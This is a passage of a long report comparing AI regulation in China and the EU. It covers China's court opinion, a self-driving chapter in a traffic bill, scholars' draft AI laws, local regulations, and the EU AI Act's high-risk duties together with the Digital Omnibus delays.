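Under Article 8, somebody whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake can ask a court, without waiting for a full trial, to order the user to stop and the provider to act. The applicant needs evidence that delay would cause harm that is difficult to repair.

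**Open-source developers.** Courts may excuse developers who release "some code modules" for AI software free of charge, if they have publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks. In *最高院出台新规* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting doubts that China's best-known open models qualify, having read the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found standard disclaimers but no account of functions or risks.

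The opinion calls for a public explanation but does not require it to be in the licence, and developers often describe a model's abilities and limits in a technical report or on its download page. The words "some code modules" seem to be the bigger problem, because a complete trained model consists mainly of billions of numerical weights, and it is unclear whether a court would call that a code module. Judges can also refuse the exemption even when a developer meets the conditions.

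**Public personal data.** Article 6 helps developers most. Training a model on personal information that people have made public themselves, or that is otherwise lawfully public, generally does not infringe their rights if the use is reasonable and they have not clearly refused. Consent is required only when the effect on the person is significant. Courts judge reasonableness by whether the model needs the data, how sensitive the data is, and what the person could have expected when publishing it. They would probably treat a restaurant owner's posted phone number differently from a patient's public post in a support group. The rule relies on people to refuse, which they can do only if they know about the training.

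The court left open whether AI output can have copyright and whether developers may train on protected works without permission. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reported that Li Jian, the judge in charge of the court's intellectual property division, said opinion was sharply divided on both questions. For now, the court plans to guide judges with selected cases. It did settle some matters of proof. A copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the content and that it closely resembles the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce facts about its training data and how the model works. Most owners could not win without that second step, because only the developer has the evidence.

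### A chapter on self-driving cars

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, an official bill that is not yet law, gives an idea of how China legislates for a single use of AI. Its chapter on autonomous vehicles starts by defining them. According to Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), they must perform the entire task of driving, continuously, in the conditions for which their makers designed them. The draft treats a car with "assisted driving", which only helps with parts of the task, like any other car, and does the same for an autonomous vehicle whose system is switched off.

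Most of the other provisions depend on that distinction. Beijing News' *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026) sets them out:

- An autonomous vehicle must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules, and its owner must register it, before it goes on the road.
- The maker or importer must ensure that the system cannot start outside its design conditions, and nobody may tamper with it.
- If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the maker or importer answers for the violation. To avoid this, the company has to prove that the system had nothing to do with it.
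- Police may obtain the car's data after a crash.
- Compulsory insurance applies, with details to come from the State Council.
- Makers may not exaggerate what the system can do.

Few AI statutes are this precise. A general law could hardly specify who deals with a red-light violation, and the carmaker, the software supplier and the importer would dispute which of them a rule about "AI providers" covered. The chapter also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the driving data.

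The quoted rule covers traffic violations, not compensation for injuries, which the Supreme People's Court partly addressed in its opinion. Under that opinion, Shen told CCTV News, when a car with assisted driving crashes, the driver, maker and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined. Zheng Fei, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that the draft is framework legislation that needs supporting regulations to fill in the details. Zhang Li, of the same university, thinks that "answering for" a violation may mean fixing the technology rather than just paying a fine, and the wording permits either reading.

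Before this chapter, China regulated autonomous driving at the national level only through departmental rules, guidance and technical standards. Local laws divided accident liability differently, and Yicai reports that the lack of a national statute made companies cautious.

### Faster and more precise?

Supporters of the Chinese approach, such as Zhi Zhenfeng, regard small rules as quick and precise. Chambers calls the approach "problem-driven" and "iterative", in contrast with the EU's single act. The record on speed is strong. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI less than five months later, and the final version was in force by mid-August 2023. The EU's AI Act was still being negotiated then, and most of its provisions began to apply only in August 2026. Part of the difference is that Chinese ministries can issue rules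 without a vote in a legislature, which would save any government time.

The claim that the rules are precise holds for couriers' pay and for switching off a personalised feed, but it is weaker for chatbots. The Hangzhou company's product falls under the 2022 provisions because it generates content with an algorithm, under the deep synthesis provisions because it synthesises text, and under the generative AI measures, which were written for products like it. Chambers lists further areas an AI company has to watch, including licensing, network security, personal information and ethics review. The duties are mostly compatible, and one document can sometimes serve several of them, but a small firm has to read all the rules to learn where they overlap.

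Several authorities may also scrutinise the same company. Procuratorial Daily reports that police penalised a supplier of training data in 2025 for handling faces and other biometric data without the required assessment, while prosecutors in Shanghai looked into an image generator that would produce pictures of soldiers smoking or in revealing clothes. The newspaper also criticises fragmentation, saying that each ministry attends only to its own area. A comprehensive law could assign responsibilities and merge procedures, but it would not do so automatically.

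The objection that these rules rank too low in law is harder to answer. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorial Daily that a court can use the generative AI measures to judge how careful a provider should have been, but not as a direct basis for deciding whether training infringed copyright. More departmental rules will not change that, so China would have to amend the Copyright Law or pass an AI law. Some scholars prefer amendment. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wants China to pursue its aims for AI mainly by repeatedly revising and interpreting existing statutes. Liu Yanhong, a criminal law professor in Beijing, thinks AI develops too fast for a single law to suit it, but also that scattered rules cannot manage its risks systematically. Liu proposes a "coordinated" model in between, which seems sensible but leaves open who would coordinate it.

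Content control is the most demanding part of the system for companies. Mishandling questions about the Party's history can keep a chatbot from launching, even though giving poor tax advice might not. Critics call this political censorship, which is a fair description of the controls on much of the first group of risks. But the Chinese government regards control of information as a purpose of the rules, so there is little reason to expect a new law to drop it.

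The same priority also limits what the rules cover. The heaviest procedures depend on influence over public opinion, so they apply to an entertainment chatbot with a large audience but can miss a program that a bank or an employer uses internally to make decisions about people. Other statutes, particularly the one on personal information, apply to such programs, but none of the three AI rules requires a security assessment simply because a system could cause someone to lose a loan or a job.

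## Draft laws by Chinese scholars and local AI regulations

Chinese scholars have written draft AI laws that specify details officials have avoided, such as who would need a permit and how large the fines would be. These drafts have no official standing, so they are evidence of little beyond the options under discussion. Provinces and cities have also passed or drafted their own AI regulations, which are official but apply only locally.

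### The Model Law: permits and a national AI office

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led by Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023. The English text is in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft has 73 articles and would apply to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in China. Article 2 extends it to activities abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interests or the rights of people and organisations in China.

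The central device is a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit (Articles 23 and 24). Providers of other AI products and services would only have to file them with the authorities within ten working days of launch (Article 44).

The draft leaves the list to a regulator, which would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked, altered, stole or misused it. These criteria come almost word for word from the Data Security Law of 2021, which uses them to rank data. They suit AI less well, because a program that screens job applicants can do harm while working exactly as intended. It is unclear whether Article 23 would put such a program on the list.

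To get a permit, a company must be incorporated in China and have a Chinese citizen in charge, as well as qualified staff, funds, quality controls and an ethics review system (Article 25). Once the paperwork is complete, the regulator has 45 days to decide and may take ten more. Because the permit covers research and development too, a laboratory would need one before starting work, when it may not yet know what its system will be able to do. It would also have to reapply whenever technical improvements changed the risks (Article 29), which for a large language model could mean at every major release.

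In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the AI safety consultancy that organised the translation, called the draft flexible and pragmatic. But he added that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the list contained. Providers of unlisted AI would still have fairly heavy duties. China's current rules require filing only from services that could influence public opinion, whereas Article 44 would require it from every provider of unlisted AI, apparently including makers of spam filters. All providers would have to test for security before launch, explain decisions that greatly affect somebody's rights, and audit their systems every two years (Articles 33, 36 and 46).

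Permit holders would also need, among other things, detailed technical documentation and a way for humans to take over at any time (Article 50). Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on, would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their work (Article 43).

A new National AI Office would be in charge of both developing and managing AI (Article 12). Giving one agency these powers would reduce the fragmentation that many Chinese lawyers complain about. But the office would have to regulate the industry it was supposed to promote, and existing ministries would probably resist losing authority to it.

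For serious violations, the office could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). A company that failed in its duties and caused harm would pay damages unless it could prove that it was not at fault (Article 66). The exemptions reward good behaviour. If a company's compliance system passes an evaluation, it can escape administrative penalties, and prosecutors may decide not to charge it (Article 69). Article 56 adds a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms may test products under adapted rules. (The text is plainly a first attempt. Article 63, which punishes work without a permit, cites the wrong article.)

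The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and kept the negative list. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

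Version 3.0, from June 2025, does more for industry. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes tax incentives for smaller firms and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, particularly where the cause of the harm is uncertain. Version 1.0 had neither. The new version also protects whistleblowers.

### The 2024 draft: critical AI under existing ministries

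*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a 96-article law without a permit system of its own. Zhang Linghan teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, and the other six drafters are five legal scholars and an engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry. The draft has much the same geographical reach as the Model Law, but Article 95 exempts personal use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI. The draft leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

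The heaviest duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids or banking networks,
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity,
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use, and
- whatever other laws and regulations add.

The draft gives no figure for the third category and leaves the grading standards to regulators.

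Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Like every provider, it must assess the risks before launch and keep the report for at least three years (Article 42). It can then start selling the program if it has any licence that other laws require. If regulators later identify the program as critical AI, the company has seven working days to register it. It must then repeat the risk assessment at least once a year, name a person responsible for safety, disclose risks to users and keep an emergency plan (Articles 52 to 56). Doctors may use the program's decisions only as a reference (Article 72). If the program were on the Model Law's negative list, the company would need a permit before starting to develop it.

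Each ministry would supervise AI in its own field, and a national mechanism would coordinate them (Articles 58 and 59). This would be easier to agree on than a new agency, because no ministry would have to give anything up. For the same reason, it might not reduce fragmentation much.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the 2024 draft flexible and tiered. Several of them are also listed as drafters of version 3.0 of the Model Law. Their description is fair for permits and regulators, but the 2024 draft is not lenient in every respect. Its maximum fine, 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, is slightly higher than the Model Law's (Article 82). People significantly affected by an AI decision could demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have it remade with human participation (Article 35). Employers could not dismiss anyone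 on the basis of AI alone (Article 37).

The draft sets different liability rules for ordinary and critical AI. The provider of an ordinary system is liable for harm if it has failed in its duties under the law, while the provider of a critical system is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). Anyone who knows of a major safety risk and does nothing may owe punitive damages in serious cases (Article 89). Companies with effective compliance systems can have their penalties reduced or waived if they cooperate (Article 93). The draft also encourages insurance, which Zhao Jingwu, one of the drafters, highlighted in comments to Global Times. Under Article 44, an insurer could inspect a company's safety measures if the contract allowed it, and raise the premium if the company neglected them.

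The exemption for free and open-source AI now looks like the draft's weakest point, because Chinese companies have openly released some of their most capable models since early 2024. Read literally, Article 95 would exempt such a model from the whole law, however powerful it was, even though Article 50 treats large foundation models as critical.

Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, if the use differs from the work's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source of the data conspicuously, which seems hard to do for a model trained on billions of web pages. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated academic proposal that concentrates on fair use for training open-source models. The Supreme People's Court left the fair-use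 question open in September 2026, so a rule on it would be one of the more valuable parts of an AI law.

### Zhejiang University: fitting the system to the task

The newest of the three drafts comes from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, home to many of China's AI companies. Four of the university's law and legislation institutes released version 1.0 on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Over almost six months, the team cut its first draft from 174 articles to 99. It visited more than 20 Hangzhou AI companies and leading internet firms, and discussed the draft with ministries.

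The team's starting point is that the danger lies less in how powerful a machine is than in a mismatch between the machine and its job. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes, explained to Red Star News that the draft would rate three things:

- **Capability**, on four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously. This depends on what tools the system can use, how long it can run by itself and how far it can change its surroundings.
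- **Cognitive maturity**, on four levels from basic to "highly controlled". This covers accuracy, the ability to notice unusual inputs and correct mistakes, and whether a human can take over.
- **The task**, on three levels of impact, according to how likely, serious and reversible the harm would be and how vulnerable the people affected are.

Sun's example is a program that reads medical scans. It can read many images quickly, but its reasoning may fail on rare and difficult diseases. A hospital that left those cases entirely to the program would create a mismatch. Sun would rather move a weak system to simpler work than scrap it.

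Tasks presumed to be high-impact would include those involving life and health, personal freedom, education and employment, large amounts of property, or law enforcement. Certain uses would be illegal whatever their level of impact. Companies would have to assess each version of a system for its specific use and setting, and reassess it when the system or task changed.

An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), sets out the theory and warns that legislating from lists of risks could mislead regulators. The warning is reasonable because a category such as "medical AI" covers both appointment reminders and diagnosis, and the same system may be safe for one and dangerous for the other. But the Zhejiang drafters still needed a list of presumed high-impact tasks, probably because companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

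The scholars Caixin interviewed in October said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller firms. A single rating system could reduce duplication if every regulator accepted the result. It might also create more work, because a small firm that updated its product every month might have to repeat the assessment each time. Sun acknowledged that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how an assessment would affect liability under existing tort law. Until these questions are answered, it will be unclear whether the draft would reduce the burden.

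### Foreign resemblances and Chinese precedents

Much in these drafts resembles the EU or Korean law, but most of it also has a precedent in China.

| Device | Where it appears | EU or Korean counterpart | Chinese precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for AI on a list | Model Law | The EU's list of high-risk uses, though these do not generally need a government permit | Negative lists for foreign investment |
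| Extra duties for critical AI | 2024 draft | The EU's high-risk systems and largest general models; Korea's high-impact AI | Critical information infrastructure in the Cybersecurity Law |
| Presumed high-impact tasks | Zhejiang draft | Korea's high-impact AI | Automated decisions with a "major impact" in the Personal Information Protection Law |
| Local representative for foreign firms | Model Law | Similar duties in both | Personal Information Protection Law |
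| Fines as a share of turnover | Model Law and 2024 draft | EU fines | Personal Information Protection Law |

In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou saw "some resemblance" between the Model Law's treatment of risk and the EU's. Copying is a less likely explanation for the resemblance to Korea's Act, at least in the first two drafts, which came out before the Act passed in December 2024. The Zhejiang team could have read the Act, but "high-impact" is an obvious enough phrase that the team and the Korean drafters could have chosen it independently.

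Neither of the older drafts mentions a foreign law, though statutes seldom do. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a journal forum that included drafters of both, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) cite legislation and policy documents from the EU, the United States and Japan as signs of a worldwide concern with safe AI, not as sources for the drafts. Scholars outside the drafting teams have been more open about borrowing from foreign law. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, recommend learning from the EU Act and adapting it to Chinese conditions, but warn that treating everything as a security matter would hurt the industry.

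### What provinces and cities have tried

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI regulations in 2022, both focused mainly on developing the industry. Shenzhen's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), in force since 1 November of that year, devotes one of its seven chapters to governance. Both cities also grade AI by risk. High-risk uses require advance assessment and risk warnings. For other uses, companies disclose information first, and regulators intervene afterwards if necessary.

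A second wave of local AI regulations began in 2026. By mid-October, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts at first review, and Guangzhou was about to hold its third review, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state news magazine Outlook. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. These texts still have "promotion" or "development" in their titles, but they contain more duties than their predecessors.

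Shenzhen's regulation requires the city government to publish lists of "application scenarios", tasks for which organisations are looking for AI. When members of the city's legislature inspected how this was working, they found that officials sometimes cared more about publishing scenarios than about getting AI into use. The city adopted their recommendations in later policies. A national law with a long chapter on promotion could easily have the same problem, since published lists are much easier to count than useful applications.

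Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers to give a person an understandable explanation, on request, of any algorithmic decision that may affect that person's rights in a field such as healthcare, finance or public administration. This duty is close to Article 35 of the 2024 scholars' draft, and a province may now test it before the national legislature does. Hangzhou's draft is meant to prevent employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs or for evading their duties to workers, and it calls for retraining policies.

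Local legislatures have limited powers. Hangzhou's draft also includes a flexible approach to "moderately" widening the fair use of copyrighted training data, according to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), but a city cannot amend the Copyright Law. It can probably do no more than promise that its own officials will be lenient, and a copyright owner could still sue. Outlook's interviewees accepted that liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross provincial borders need national legislation.

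### How much such drafts have counted before

Scholars' drafts have sometimes strongly influenced Chinese legislation. For the Contract Law of 1999, the legislature's staff had scholars from about a dozen institutions write the first full draft, then reworked it themselves. By contrast, DigiChina found little of a 2005 scholars' draft in the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021. A government office had asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to work on the subject, but the project stalled for years after the team produced its draft. Technology and law had changed by the time officials resumed it.

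A government request therefore did not guarantee influence, and none of the three AI drafts is known to have been requested by the government. Their drafters do have some access to government, however. Government advisers worked on the Model Law, the Zhejiang team consulted ministries while doing research for Hangzhou's draft regulation, and Zhang Linghan comments in the state press on how local rules could prepare the way for a national law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* treats the academic proposals as insight into the possible direction of legislation, which is reasonable if that direction is understood to be only possible.

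The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 resembles the 2024 draft, but this is weak evidence that the draft influenced it. Among other similarities, both base liability on fault, set out a notice procedure for harmful output and give relief to open-source developers. The Civil Code already contained the fault rule and the notice procedure. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave CCTV News (央视新闻) a practical reason for the open-source relief, saying that developers who give software away cannot control what others do with it.

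If an official bill appears and proposes a National AI Office, that would be a fairly clear sign that its drafters drew on the Model Law. Duties graded by risk would be weaker evidence, because they could have come from many other sources.

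## The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most demanding rules, the duties for high-risk AI systems, do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but six days before that deadline an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Companies are still waiting for most of the technical standards that would specify how to comply.

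### What counts as AI, and whose AI

Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may go on learning after its release, but it doesn't have to. (The amended Act is easiest to follow in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy.)

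The Act distinguishes AI systems from other software by their ability to infer. A program that has learned to grade essays from thousands of marked examples is an AI system, while a spreadsheet that calculates final grades with a fixed formula is not. But the category is not limited to machine learning, because the Omnibus added a list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI, and the list includes expert systems, which can apply rules that people wrote.

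The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that some automated decision-making falls outside the Act. This is an odd result for the people affected, because the owner of a crude formula has no duties under the Act even though the formula can reject an applicant as unfairly as a neural network can.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. Suppose a company in Toronto sells its essay-marking program to a public university in Lyon. The company is the provider, meaning the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The university is the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally. Because the program is high-risk, the company must appoint a representative in the EU before selling it there. The representative keeps the key documents for ten years and answers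 to the authorities.

The Act would apply even if the company kept the software in Canada. If the university sent the essays to Toronto and got back only the grades, somebody would still be using the system's output in the EU. A company usually knows where its customers are, so this test is easier to apply than the one in the Chinese scholars' Model Law, which depends on possible effects in China.

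The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, products still in development (unless the company is testing them in real-world conditions), people's private use, and AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties. This open-source exemption is much narrower than the one in the 2024 Chinese scholars' draft.

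A customer can become a provider without intending to. If the Lyon university set up a general chatbot to grade essays, it would change the system's purpose and take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would then have to supply documentation, technical access and a list of known weaknesses, unless it had clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Large AI companies can easily put such a sentence in their terms of use, which would leave the university with duties it could hardly meet alone.

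### The four tiers

**Banned practices.** Article 5 originally banned eight practices, and the Omnibus added two. The original bans cover

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm,
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life,
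- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits,
- building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV,
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons,
- sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, and
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and imminent threats to life.

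Most of these bans are narrower than they sound. An advertisement that plays on vanity is legal unless it impairs people's judgment badly enough to make significant harm likely. Police may use software to help assess a suspect if objective facts already link that person to a crime.

The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law only if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system to produce such material. China's Supreme People's Court addressed the same problem by letting victims seek a fast court order once an image exists.

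**High-risk systems.** Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside safety check before the product is sold. Many medical devices, lifts and toys can qualify.

The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

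- biometrics,
- critical infrastructure,
- education,
- employment,
- essential services such as credit, public benefits and emergency calls,
- law enforcement,
- migration and border control, and
- justice and democratic processes.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to the products listed in Section B of its Annex I, which include cars and aircraft. Instead, EU lawmakers and the Commission are to write similar requirements into the laws for those industries. The EU thus has a general AI statute but still leaves self-driving cars largely to vehicle law, much as China is doing in its traffic bill. EU lawmakers were evidently familiar with the concern Zhi Zhenfeng raises, that industries differ too much for one set of rules.

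A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk and does one of four modest jobs. University admissions offer an example of each:

| Exception in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by faculty |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Tidying the language of an examiner's comments |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgment | Flagging an examiner who has become unusually harsh |
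| Preparing for an assessment | Translating foreign certificates for an admissions officer |

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, behaviour or reliability. A program that ranked the applicants in this way would always be high-risk.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before launch, show this to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but a draft was still open for comment until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Companies with borderline systems have had to rely on their own judgment for longer than the legislature intended.

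Whether a system is high-risk also depends largely on what the provider says it is for. "Intended purpose" includes statements in advertising and sales material, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling its program a writing aid in the manual while selling it to schools as an automatic examiner. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already listed. If AI caused serious harm in an unlisted area, the EU would need new legislation. The Zhejiang scholars' warning about lists of risks applies here.

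For some AI systems, the Act requires transparency more than safety checks. For example, providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. High-risk systems can also have transparency duties.

**Everything else.** The AI in a video game, for example, faces almost no duties under the Act, although privacy and consumer law still apply. The main exception is AI literacy, which covers every provider and deployer. (General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, have a separate chapter with duties based on their capabilities.)

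### What a high-risk provider must do

The Toronto company's essay-marking program falls under education in Annex III. From December 2027, the company would have to complete most of the following work before selling the program in the EU.

The company would begin with risk management (Article 9). It must identify how the program could harm students' health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, then reduce those risks through better design, safeguards or information for the university. It must repeat this throughout the program's life and test the program against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how many wrongly failed students would be acceptable, so the company initially decides.

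Article 10 requires the essays used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If nearly all came from native French speakers, the program might penalise other students for harmless turns of phrase. The company must look for such bias and correct it. To find it, the company may need data on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. Article 4a allows the company to use such data if no other data will do, provided that it secures the data and deletes it afterwards.

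The company must draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18). The program must record events automatically, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also give the university instructions that state how accurate the program is, when it is likely to fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of students (Article 13).

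Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets examiners understand the program's limits, notice when something is wrong, overrule a grade and stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The university must choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the program. The Act does not say how much time they need, though, and an examiner who has to approve 400 grades in a morning will probably approve them all without careful review.

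Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whereas China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots. One number could hardly suit everything from exam grading to border control, so the EU left the details to harmonised standards. Until those exist, providers have to work out for themselves what is "appropriate".

The company also needs a quality management system (Article 17), a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data, incident reports and who is responsible for what. Setting it up may be the largest job for a start-up that has never sold a regulated product.

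Then comes the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before sale. Who carries it out depends on the type of system (Article 43):

- For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider checks its own work. No outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, the provider may check its own work if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. (If the system is for police or immigration authorities, a public regulator takes this role.)
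- For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure that product law already requires and adds the AI requirements to it.

The essay marker belongs to the largest group, so the Toronto company would assess itself, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. At launch, the EU's system, often called the strictest in the world, is less strict for this company than China's is for a public chatbot, which needs official approval. The EU relies more on records that regulators can demand later. That is cheaper for everyone, but an honest mistake or a dishonest assessment could go unnoticed until a student complains.

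The provider must also register the program in the EU database before selling it. The Lyon university, as a public body, must register as a user, and it may not use the program if it finds that the provider has not registered it. Because it is a public body, the university must also assess how the program could affect students' fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27).

After the sale, the company collects information on how the program performs and uses it in risk management (Article 72). If the program no longer meets the requirements, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The company must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73). These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against a group of students could count.

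The university must also monitor the program. If it has reason to think the program poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the program and inform the company and the regulator. Students can complain to the regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision based on the program. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists these rights under Articles 85 and 86.

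### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they were still arguing over the products in Annex I. The member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

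Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). More than a quarter of those taking part abstained, so the margin somewhat overstates its support. The Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

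The dates now stand as follows:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models and rules on governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; machine-readable marking by generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
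| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

As of early December 2026, the bans and the transparency duties apply, but hardly any of the high-risk regime does. The Omnibus postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties. It did not postpone the articles on registration, monitoring after sale or the right to an explanation, so on paper these have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

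A generous exemption applies to the last row of the table. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains that one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover every later unit of the same type and model. If the Toronto company sold its program to one private school in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to other private schools indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date by which they must comply.

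The Omnibus left the main high-risk duties nearly intact but changed a good deal around them:

- **Safety components.** AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift escapes, while software that decides whether the doors may close does not.
- **Machinery.** AI in industrial machines moves to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
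- **Overlapping duties.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well, so that companies can skip the corresponding duties in the AI Act.
- **AI literacy.** Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. Before, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- **Bias checks.** Deployers, and providers of AI that is not high-risk, may now also use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.
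- **Smaller firms.** More companies can use simplified documentation, including "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business.
- **Registration.** Providers that rely on the exceptions in Article 6(3) must still register, but with less information.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat these changes as a general pause in regulation. Banks, for example, welcomed the extra time for their high-risk systems, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), but since August they have had to tell customers about their use of chatbots.

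### The argument over the delay

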